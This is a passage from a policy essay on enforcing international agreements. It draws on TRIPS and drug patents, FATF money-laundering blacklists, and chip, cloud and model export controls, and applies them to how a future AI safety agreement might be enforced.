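China's record shows how hard it is to fix weak enforcement through trade disputes. China rewrote its laws to join the WTO in 2001, but piracy remained widespread. In 2007 the United States complained to the WTO that Chinese prosecutors could not bring criminal charges against people caught with fewer than 500 pirated copies. A WTO panel ruled in 2009 that the United States had not produced enough evidence that this threshold let commercial-scale piracy go unpunished. The panel did find that China had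 wrongly denied copyright to works its censors had not approved, and that its customs service had been too ready to auction off seized counterfeits. China amended both rules in 2010, but the changes did little to stop the sale of pirated films.

A second American case, in 2018, concerned rules that put foreign companies at a disadvantage when they licensed technology to Chinese firms. China repealed the disputed provisions the next year, but by then the United States had also imposed Section 301 tariffs on a large share of Chinese exports, so it is hard to tell whether the case or the tariffs led to the repeal. In 2025 arbitrators agreed with the European Union that Chinese courts had broken TRIPS by barring patent owners from pursuing lawsuits abroad. All these cases concerned written rules or court orders, which a complainant can show to a judge much more easily than it can prove that a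 government is making too little effort to enforce its laws.

### Who paid for drug patents?

India is a good place to measure the cost of drug patents, because Indian companies were selling copies of drugs still under patent in the United States. Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia, in *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals* (2006), studied quinolones, a family of antibiotics that includes ciprofloxacin. They used monthly prices and sales from 1999 and 2000 to estimate how Indian buyers switched between products when prices changed. They then simulated a market in which patents had forced out the Indian versions, leaving only those sold by foreign companies.

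Without price controls, the foreign companies would have raised their prices by between 100 and 400 percent. Even if the government had held prices at their old level, India would have lost about $305 million a year, or about half the value of its antibiotic sales in 2000. Only $50 million of this would have been Indian producers' lost profits. Patients would have borne most of the rest, partly because Indian companies' products were easier to find in shops.

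With those price controls, foreign companies would have gained only $19.6 million a year. India would have lost about $15 for every dollar they gained. This estimate does not count the benefits of any new medicines that the prospect of patents might have encouraged companies to develop.

The actual effects were much milder after India introduced drug patents in 2005. Duggan and colleagues compared the prices of about 1,000 drug ingredients before and after patents were granted. An ingredient's price rose by 3 to 6 percent on average, or by about 20 percent if only one company had been selling it when the system began. The number of companies selling a typical patented ingredient hardly changed.

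The two studies are compatible because Chaudhuri and colleagues simulated a stricter system than India adopted, one that pushed every copy off the market. In India, companies already making a drug before its patent was granted could continue if they paid the owner a reasonable royalty. Older drugs got weaker protection, and the government could control prices or issue compulsory licenses. It seldom did either, but the possibility may have kept prices down. Duggan and colleagues suggest that this possibility is why the maker of Sovaldi, a hepatitis C cure with an American list price of $84,000, agreed to sell it for $900 in about 90 developing countries.

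The freedom that India's negotiators had defended thus greatly reduced the harm from rules they had not wanted, but it also reduced the benefits that the rules' supporters had promised. Duggan and colleagues found little sign that new drugs reached India faster after the reform.

### The fight over medicines

The AIDS epidemic provoked the strongest resistance to TRIPS. By the late 1990s, drug combinations could keep people with HIV alive, but they cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. In 1997 South Africa, where millions of people were infected, passed a law that would let it import cheaper versions of patented medicines. About 40 drug companies sued in 1998 to block the law, and the US government pressed South Africa to change it.

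The lawsuit badly damaged the companies' public image. AIDS activists in South Africa and the United States campaigned against it, and in May 2000 President Clinton promised that his government would stop pressing African countries for stricter rules on AIDS drugs than TRIPS required. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination of AIDS drugs for $350 a year, which made the difference in price obvious. The companies dropped the case that April.

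Rich countries then discovered that they might need compulsory licenses too. In October 2001, after someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, the US health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on ciprofloxacin unless the company cut the drug's price, which it did. Three weeks later, WTO members met in Doha. African governments led the developing countries there, although they had played little part in negotiating TRIPS.

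The resulting Doha Declaration stated that TRIPS should not prevent members from protecting public health, and that each member could decide when to grant compulsory licenses. It did not change the text of TRIPS and, as Watal points out, it confirmed freedoms that members already had. But a health minister who wanted to use those freedoms could now cite a declaration that the United States had agreed to.

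Members did have to change the text of TRIPS to help countries without drug factories. It said that medicines made under a compulsory license had to be mainly for the country that issued the license, which limited exports to countries that couldn't make their own. In 2003 members agreed to let those countries import the medicines under a special export license. They later made this permanent in Article 31bis, which took effect in 2017 and was the first amendment to any WTO agreement.

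Article 31bis has been of little use. The only known shipments under it were of AIDS medicine from Canada to Rwanda, in 2008 and 2009. The exporter needed a separate license for a fixed quantity going to a named country, and had to use special packaging to stop anyone from reselling the pills elsewhere. The Canadian manufacturer found the process so burdensome that it did not want to repeat it.

The same conflict returned with Covid-19. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed suspending much of TRIPS for vaccines, treatments and tests during the pandemic, and more than 100 countries supported them. The United States supported a waiver in May 2021, but only for vaccines, while the European Union, Britain and Switzerland remained opposed. A compromise in June 2022 let developing countries produce and export patented vaccines more freely for five years. Apparently no country has used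 it. It did not cover treatments or tests, and vaccines were no longer scarce when it was agreed.

Twenty years of resistance to TRIPS changed its politics more than its text. The agreement's main obligations from 1995 are still in force, and no country has left the WTO to escape them.

### Would an AI safety agreement go the same way?

TRIPS is the best evidence so far that trade linkage can make countries adopt rules they do not want. Its method would be harder to repeat, because in 1994 the United States and Europe wanted the same thing and were creating a new trade organization that everyone else needed to join. Today the WTO already exists, and the United States and China have not agreed on an AI safety standard that they could attach to a new organization.

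AI safety rules would also have a different purpose from those in TRIPS. A patent makes the buyers of a medicine pay its owner, and in 1994 most of the owners were in rich countries. An AI safety standard would aim to prevent accidents and attacks that could hurt people anywhere, so a country that complied would also be protecting itself. That should make the rules easier to accept and harder to denounce as a transfer of wealth, though much would depend on who wrote them. Brazil's ambassador complained during the TRIPS talks that the agreement would freeze the rich countries' lead in technology. A limit on computing power would invite the same complaint if companies that had already trained frontier models helped draft it.

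An AI safety agreement would be harder to enforce than TRIPS, which depends on injured companies to find violations. Pfizer notices when another firm sells its drug, and has a strong incentive to collect evidence and take it to its government. If an AI laboratory skips a safety test, there may be no victim to complain until something goes wrong. An AI agreement would therefore need inspectors to find violations.

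Delay and patchy compliance would also matter more in an AI safety agreement than they did under TRIPS. When India took until 2005 to patent medicines, foreign companies lost some sales but still earned money elsewhere. If a country with a frontier AI industry passed a good law and then failed to apply it, the other members might be no safer than before. Deere's findings suggest that the countries with the least AI development could be the first to pass laws, perhaps by copying another country's law, while the more capable ones looked for flexibility in how they complied.

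## Do financial blacklists change what governments do?

The FATF has only about 40 full members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards against money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income) and terrorist financing. Unlike the WTO, it can't authorize tariffs against a country that breaks its rules. Instead, it puts countries on grey and black lists, and the pressure on them comes mostly from banks and investors that act on the lists without any government ordering them to.

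### From an evaluation to a closed account

The FATF's standards, known as the 40 Recommendations, require governments to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing and to confiscate criminals' money. Governments must also require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. About once a decade, a team of experts evaluates each country, giving separate grades for its laws ("technical compliance") and for how well they work ("effectiveness"). The team visits the country and discusses a draft report with the government before FATF members debate the report.

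A country that does badly usually gets a year to improve. If it falls short, the FATF can put it on the grey list, and its government commits to an action plan with deadlines. Bulgaria made that commitment in October 2023. Its plan included keeping an accurate register of who owns companies and supervising currency exchangers and estate agents. In June 2026 the FATF judged the plan substantially complete and called for a visit to check that the reforms were real, and in October it took Bulgaria off the list.

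The black list is for countries that don't cooperate. The FATF asks all governments to require extra checks on business with these countries and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as closing the branches of North Korean banks. It makes no such request for grey-listed countries. The FATF's *grey list* notice (2026) encourages governments to take its findings into account but warns against "cutting-off entire classes of customers".

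National rules vary. The US Treasury's financial crime unit tells American banks only that they should consider the FATF's stance when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Britain used to require extra checks on customers in both grey-listed and black-listed countries. Since June 30, 2026, its list-based requirement has covered only the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026).

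Banks have strong reasons to be careful even where the law leaves the decision to them. To send dollars abroad, a bank in Nepal normally needs an account at a correspondent bank, a larger bank with access to the American payment system. If criminals' money passes through that account, American authorities can punish the correspondent. In 2012 HSBC paid $1.9 billion for breaking US sanctions and for weak controls that let Mexican drug traffickers launder money. Two years later BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for sanctions violations, and a New York regulator barred parts of its business from clearing dollar payments for a year.

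A correspondent bank that earns little from its Nepalese accounts may close them or raise its fees when Nepal joins the grey list. Investors may also treat the listing as a warning. Local banks and exporters then have a reason to press their government for reform. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that it works when investors trust the assessor and the countries under review compete for capital.

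### From the first blacklist to today's

For its first eleven years the FATF relied on peer review, and its members explicitly rejected a blacklist. In June 2000 it named 15 "Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories", including Israel, Liechtenstein, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. It added eight more in 2001. Some of the listed countries acted fast. Israel passed a money-laundering law within two months of being named. Russia passed one in 2001, left the list in 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003.

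The list covered only countries outside the FATF. These countries complained that a group of mostly rich countries was judging them by rules they had not helped to write. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which began assessing countries against the FATF's standards in 2002, also wanted a more cooperative approach. The FATF stopped adding countries and removed the last one, Myanmar, in October 2006.

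After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 countries asked for a tougher approach, and the current two-list system began in 2010. It applies to FATF members too, and Iceland, Turkey and South Africa have all been on the grey list.

The FATF updates the lists every February, June and October. The black list is now North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and the FATF asks for countermeasures against the first two. At its October 2026 meeting, the FATF removed Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta. That left 18 jurisdictions on the grey list: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. The FATF warned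 that it would consider further steps if Vietnam did not make progress by the next meeting.

### Does listing cost a country money?

The largest estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by the IMF economists Kida and Paetzold, which used quarterly data on emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Its main estimate covers 81 countries, 28 of which the FATF had grey-listed. Countries with weak controls on dirty money often have other problems that put investors off, so Kida and Paetzold had to separate the effect of listing from everything else. They started with 2,842 possible control variables, such as credit ratings and American interest rates, and used a statistical technique called lasso to select the ones that mattered.

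In one study, capital inflows fell by 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP in the quarters around a listing. A country with an annual GDP of $100 billion would therefore lose about $1.9 billion a quarter. The drop was spread across foreign companies' direct investments, purchases of stocks and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans.

That is a very large effect for a list that doesn't require anyone to do anything, and there are reasons to doubt its size. Only about 0.7 percent of the observations involved a listing. The estimate falls to 4.8 percent when the economists count only the quarter of the announcement and the quarters just before and after it. A simpler analysis of the same data shows inflows recovering after the initial fall, so a country might be able to wait for the recovery.

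*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller effect. It covered 86 countries, including 45 that the FATF had grey-listed, and added data on messages between banks. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or roughly $300 million to $650 million a quarter for the same $100 billion economy. The estimate may be smaller partly because Lagarda and Verastegui set out to isolate the effect of the formal listing from whatever banks had already done during the evaluation. They also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions and found an immediate drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

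Countries that left the list regained only 40 to 70 percent of what they had lost, probably because banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed. Incomplete recovery makes the threat of listing more frightening, but it also reduces the reward for reform for listed countries.

Other studies found much smaller effects. Kida and Paetzold summarize a study of 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 that found little systematic effect on bank flows, and another of 126 countries that found no consistent effect on total foreign claims. A study of payment messages from 2004 to 2014 found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer. Morse estimated that bank inflows fell by 15 to 16 percent, but only 10 of the 39 countries she studied had been on the list.

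Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether markets enforce the lists at all. In later work, they reanalyzed the statistical evidence on bank flows with more complete data and newer methods, and found no statistically significant link between listing and bank flows, foreign investment in companies, portfolio investment or World Bank aid.

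They also looked at how banks make decisions. A bank has to check its customers against dozens or even hundreds of lists, some of which conflict. It can also buy detailed reports on individual clients from specialist companies, and knowing that a client is Kenyan adds little to such a report. The FATF's list should therefore matter most for customers too small to be worth investigating.

Listing probably reduces payments and investment into poorer countries that depend on foreign banks, but the size of the reduction is unsettled, and I wouldn't plan around the IMF figure. The evidence also covers only formal channels, so some of the missing money may be arriving through informal transfer networks or cryptocurrency.

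### Passing laws under threat

Governments act as if being blacklisted will damage their economies. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a La Trobe University study for Germany's development agency, notes that talk of economic damage has been used as "a strategic tool" to raise compliance, and that businesses and civil society have sometimes used it to put pressure on their own governments. Case-Ruchala and Nance call the belief in the lists' financial power a "rational myth". They argue that reluctant governments change their rules because they expect a punishment that usually doesn't happen.

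Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than unlisted ones. Fear of losing capital may be only part of the reason. A listed government also gets a plan stating which laws to pass and by when, and officials who already wanted those laws can use the deadline to get them through parliament.

Pakistan is a harder test because the FATF's demands touched on its security policy. The FATF grey-listed it in 2018, partly over armed groups that operate against India. Pakistan passed new laws, and its courts jailed Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, for terrorist financing. It left the list in 2022. But Hindustan Times' *FATF chief* (2026) reported that at the October 2026 meeting India complained that Pakistan had still failed to crack down on Masood Azhar, the head of another group, while the FATF's president said that Pakistan was taking measures. Four years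 of pressure thus changed Pakistan's laws and put some militants in prison, but it remained unclear whether Pakistan had given up its ties to such groups.

Iran has conceded much less. It agreed to an action plan in 2016 but has not addressed most of it. It recently ratified two treaties that the FATF had asked for, but with reservations that the FATF considers too broad. Its law still does not adequately criminalize terrorist financing. Full compliance would make it hard for Iran to fund its armed allies abroad. Blacklisting also added little pressure, because American sanctions had already cut Iran's banks off from most foreign business.

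### Better laws, uncertain results

The FATF reported in April 2022 that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards*, 2022). The lists can't be the only cause of this improvement, because countries that never came close to being listed improved their laws too.

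Practice lagged far behind the law. According to Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says*, about half of countries had the laws they needed to find out who really owns a company, but only 9 percent met the FATF's test for applying them effectively. Many struggled to prosecute major cross-border cases. MONEYVAL, the European body that evaluates countries outside the FATF's core membership, found its members only moderately effective in 2022 and especially weak at securing convictions and confiscating assets, according to eucrim's *MONEYVAL Annual Report for 2022*.

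A government can pass a law in weeks to satisfy evaluators, but training investigators and convicting well-connected criminals takes years and makes enemies. The FATF's new round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on effectiveness for this reason.

Nobody knows whether all this has reduced money laundering. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized less than 1 percent of it, but an estimate for one year cannot show a trend. Ronald Pol, a critic of the system, argued in 2020 that it had reduced criminals' finances by less than 0.1 percent and had cost businesses more than a hundred times the sums recovered. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), from a coalition that includes banks and public authorities, acknowledges that compliance costs hundreds of billions of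 dollars a year but that its preventive effect "goes unmeasured".

Defenders can reply that confiscation is the wrong measure, since good controls would prevent some crimes. Wagman credits the system with bringing down the Islamic State's finances. However, the group lived largely off oil and taxes in territory it later lost to military campaigns, so it is hard to tell how much financial controls contributed.

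### Who pays, and who escapes

Banks often respond to the risk of fines by dropping whole groups of customers, which is known as de-risking. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia, where many families lived on transfers from relatives abroad. Somalia was not on the FATF's lists. Barclays was reacting to the general risk of being punished for someone else's transfer, which a listing increases.

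Charities working in war zones have had similar trouble. Until 2016 the FATF's standards called nonprofits "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists, which gave banks a reason to avoid them and governments an excuse to control them. In 2020 Turkey passed a law, which it presented as necessary to meet FATF standards, that let the interior minister suspend charity staff facing terrorism charges. Turkish prosecutors have often brought such charges against government critics. The FATF now asks governments not to disrupt legitimate charitable work, but it does not control how they or their banks respond.

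The largest powers seem to face less pressure. In 2016, the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for rules on company ownership, because criminals could easily hide behind anonymous American companies. It did not grey-list the United States, whose other grades were high enough to keep it off the list. Congress passed an ownership-reporting law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. A small country that did this would have to worry about losing its correspondent banks, because it relies on a payment system based in the United States.

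Russia shows how hard it is to keep such lists apart from wider conflicts. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia was still suspended in February 2026, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF calls for enhanced due diligence and countermeasures*. But the FATF has not put Russia on either list, although Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to. The FATF decides by consensus, and its members include China and India. Russia also did fairly well in its last evaluation, in 2019. Leaving Russia off the lists supports the charge that powerful countries escape them, though adding it because of the war would have made them look political.

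In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to take pressure off the poorest countries. Among countries with bad evaluations, it now gives priority to FATF members, high-income countries, and countries with financial sectors larger than $10 billion. It will review the least-developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and will give them two years instead of one to improve before listing them. The change has had little time to affect the lists. The four countries that joined the grey list in 2026 had all been evaluated in 2024, under the previous round, and Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen are still on it.

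An AI body could similarly review only countries with large data centers or frontier developers. That would spare poor countries an expensive evaluation, but the body would have to watch for developers moving to countries it did not review.

### Who would enforce an AI list?

Expert panels of the kind Wagman proposes could publish a list of countries with weak AI rules, but getting companies to act on it would be harder. A bank avoids a grey-listed country because its regulator could punish it for letting dirty money pass through its accounts. A company that buys a chatbot subscription from a country with lax AI rules faces no comparable risk. If a developer there lost control of a frontier model, the company would suffer whether or not it had been a customer. Some investors might prefer the lax country because developers there could move faster. For an AI list to work like the FATF's, governments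 would first have to make dealing with a listed country legally risky.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are the best candidates to carry that risk because they supply something frontier developers need, much as correspondent banks supply dollars. A coalition could require them to find out who is renting large clusters from a listed country and whether the renter has passed the coalition's safety tests, and fine them if they don't. The FATF's experience suggests that some would find it cheaper to turn away every customer from that country, including hospitals and universities. Cloud companies outside the coalition could also take the business.

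A law could also make companies liable for harm caused by foreign models they build into their products. A carmaker, for example, might be liable for a voice assistant from a listed country unless it had checked the model itself. This would work best for ordinary accidents. Damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owned, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough. Insurers could charge more for covering products from listed countries, but only if their customers faced lawsuits.

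Banks already have the staff and software to apply country blacklists. If regulators fined banks for financing developers that skipped safety tests, the banks would probably respond quickly. But they know little about AI, and a bank that can't tell a careful developer from a reckless one may refuse to finance either.

All these penalties require a government powerful enough to impose them on foreign companies. The United States can punish a French bank because the bank needs dollars. An AI list would need American support to have the same reach, which would make it hard to use against the United States. China would also be hard to pressure, because its developers can raise much of their money at home. Lagarda and Verastegui found that grey-listing mainly hurt emerging economies that were open to trade and foreign capital. An AI list would probably have a similar effect, and might do more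 to stop developers from moving to such countries than to restrain the United States and China, where most of them work.

An AI list would also have to be much faster. Bosnia and Herzegovina received its evaluation in December 2024 and joined the grey list in June 2026. Developers can release several generations of frontier models in 18 months, so a country could build the system the evaluators were worried about before being listed.

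## What could be withheld from a country that stays out of an AI agreement?

If banks and cloud companies would not avoid a listed country voluntarily, governments would have to withhold something themselves. They could refuse to supply AI chips, computing time or models, or refuse to buy AI services or goods made with AI. Such a threat is strong only if the coalition controls most of the supply or demand and the outsider can't soon find a replacement or a way around the ban.

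### Chips and the machines that make them

Advanced chips come from a smaller group of companies than most other AI inputs. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. Two South Korean companies and one American one make nearly all the high-speed memory that the chips need. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Japan supplies specialized chemicals and other equipment. Five governments acting together could therefore stop almost any country from buying advanced chips legally.

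If a coalition cut off a country's supply of chips, the country would need many years to build its own, because any chip factory needs machines from the same few companies. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Chinese factories print fine patterns by using older machines several times on each layer, which is slower and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but that it had not yet produced a working chip. The older machines also need spare parts and visits from the manufacturers' engineers, so a coalition could reduce the output of existing factories by withholding these.

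In principle, Taiwan and the Netherlands could put the same pressure on the United States, but that is hard to imagine because ASML's machines contain American parts and Taiwan depends on American help for its defense.

A ban on new chips leaves a country with the chips it already has. Suppose an outsider owns 10 percent of the world's AI computing power when the ban begins, and everyone else doubles their stock each year. After three years, the outsider's share would fall to 1.4 percent. That is a large loss, but it would matter little to a government that expected to reach its goal within a year.

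### The rule that put countries in tiers

The nearest thing to a worldwide trial of chip conditions was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a US rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It allowed 18 allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, to buy American chips almost freely. China, Russia and about 20 other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none. Most countries, including India, Saudi Arabia, Poland and Switzerland, could each import roughly 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027.

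A government in the middle group could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Companies could get more chips by becoming "verified end users", which required them to meet standards on physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, and to report regularly to the US government. The administration wanted to prevent theft and resale. The conditions did not cover how customers tested the models they trained, but officials could have added a safety requirement.

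The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia and Oracle had criticized it, and Microsoft had warned that customers in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers. The rule put only ten of the European Union's 27 members in the top group, although all 27 share a single market. In the week of the announcement, President Trump was in the Gulf promoting large data center deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

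Companies never had to comply, so it is unknown whether the conditions would have changed other governments' policies. The episode does show that allies resent a low ranking and that chip companies will fight a rule that limits their sales. A safety agreement might provoke less resentment if any country that met the standard could buy chips freely, whereas the 2025 rule gave Poland no published way into the top group.

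The caps were also far too loose for some treaties researchers have proposed. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that speed in training. At that rate, 50,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, in 14 hours. Even 1,700 chips, which the rule let most customers order without a license, could do it in 17 days. Enforcing a limit that low would require inspections as well as an almost complete chip ban.

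Smuggling matters less if an agreement covers only the largest training runs, because the same 1,700 chips would take more than four and a half years to complete a run of 10^26 operations.

### What reaches China anyway

The United States has restricted AI chip sales to China since October 2022, but it keeps changing the rules. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits, and in July it said it would allow sales again. In December it decided to allow the more powerful H200. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that one approved buyer had a Beijing office that appeared vacant and owners linked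 to a fund on the department's blacklist.

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by early November 2026. Later that month, Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had US approval, according to a Bloomberg report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The United States therefore has even less left to withhold. Offering more sales might not tempt China either, because Chinese regulators have at times told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips.

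Chinese manufacturers have meanwhile taken much of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. Mills reports that they held 41 percent of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent. These figures probably overstate China's independence, because market share does not measure how powerful the chips are and some of the Chinese companies' chips were partly made in Taiwan. US officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Taiwan's TSMC had made more than two million of the main components for Huawei's AI chips, and that Huawei had obtained these components through other companies.

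Smugglers supply much of the rest. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, but one would expect this gap if smugglers lied to Malaysian officials about where the servers were going and had less reason to lie on arrival.

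*美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation that traced one route. In March 2023 the United States blacklisted Inspur, a Chinese server maker, but not its American affiliate Aivres, which kept buying from Nvidia. Aivres later became a supplier to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that grew out of a Chinese games company's foreign arm. In one year Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate imported $4.6 billion of equipment from Aivres. American inspectors who visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024 found advanced chips still in their boxes.

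Grunewald writes that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's auditors at first could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. In another case, a Bangkok company reportedly received servers worth at least $2.5 billion. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. An exporter that had asked for proof of a power supply might have caught this before shipping anything.

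A ban based only on the buyer's address would also miss some Chinese customers in the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found at least two California companies with Chinese owners among Nvidia's customers.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If so, closing both routes would cut what Chinese developers can use nearly in half. The existing controls may still have limited China's supply, because without them it might have bought several times as much. But in the ten-country example, an outsider that kept half its trade had little reason to join, and these routes are large enough that withholding chips might also give an outsider little reason to join.

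### Renting computing power

A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes and reconnect it just as fast, whereas a government can't recall a chip after it is sold. This makes cloud access well suited to being withheld until a country meets a condition, then restored. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than half of the world cloud market. A coalition could block access only to large clusters of AI chips, so that hospitals and shops in a country outside the agreement keep their ordinary cloud services.

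Until now the United States has mostly not restricted the renting of chips. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad. According to Grunewald, this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China.

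On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that will require exporters to get a license before sending advanced chips to overseas data centers that provide significant computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries (Inquisitr, *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips*, 2026). Data centers will have to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. Exporters will also need new licenses to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will divert them (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Companies have 90 days to comply.

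For those five countries, the rule comes close to an export condition, since a buyer can get chips by convincing Washington that the chips will not be diverted. Malaysia, one of the five, had already tried to satisfy the United States. In July 2025, when Washington was reportedly considering limits on the country, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. The threat apparently changed Malaysia's law, as the FATF's threats have changed other countries' laws. Sixteen months later, Malaysia was on the list anyway. Other governments may conclude that a new law is not enough, or that the United States will restrict them whatever they do.

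An outsider could also turn to Chinese cloud companies, such as Alibaba and Huawei. How well they could replace American ones depends on how many chips they can get, so a cloud ban would work best together with a chip ban.

### Access to the best models

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have the strongest public models, are all American. They keep the trained parameters on their own computers and sell access over the internet, so they could cut off a country as quickly as a cloud company could. Customers there might get around the block through resellers or subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies outside China that are majority Chinese-owned.

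An outsider that lost access to these models would not fall far behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Benchmarks may miss differences that matter in real work, and the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. Still, few governments would accept burdensome safety rules to avoid a three-month delay.

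Losing access to closed models would hurt more if the gap between them and free models widened. That could happen if chip controls tightened, if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, or if American companies found a way to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. An outsider also needs chips to run a downloaded model for millions of users. A coalition that controlled the chips would keep some influence over countries that use free models, but it could not stop a small group from running one.

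### Banning a file

Refusing imports of a downloadable model is difficult because once someone in a member country has copied the file, nothing has to cross the border again. For example, in January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the company's open-weight models and run them on their own computers.

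A member country could order websites to remove the model file and forbid cloud companies to offer it. It could also forbid businesses to use the model, which would turn an import ban into a rule for its own citizens. Inspectors could enforce this rule at large companies. Even if a company had adapted and renamed the model, an inspector with access to the file could often recognize it, because such adaptation usually changes the parameters only slightly.

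The ban might also hurt members more than the developer. Moonshot earns money when customers pay to use Kimi on Moonshot's servers, but little or nothing when a foreign company downloads the model and runs it itself. Under a ban, that company would have to rebuild its product without Kimi.

American companies would face this problem too. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among their examples. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended supporting American alternatives and keeping the Chinese models out of federal contract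 work and sensitive infrastructure, where the government can inspect what its suppliers use, but they did not propose a general ban.

### Europe's conditions for selling AI

Services that run on the developer's own servers are easier to exclude, and the EU already sets safety conditions for them. Its 2024 AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

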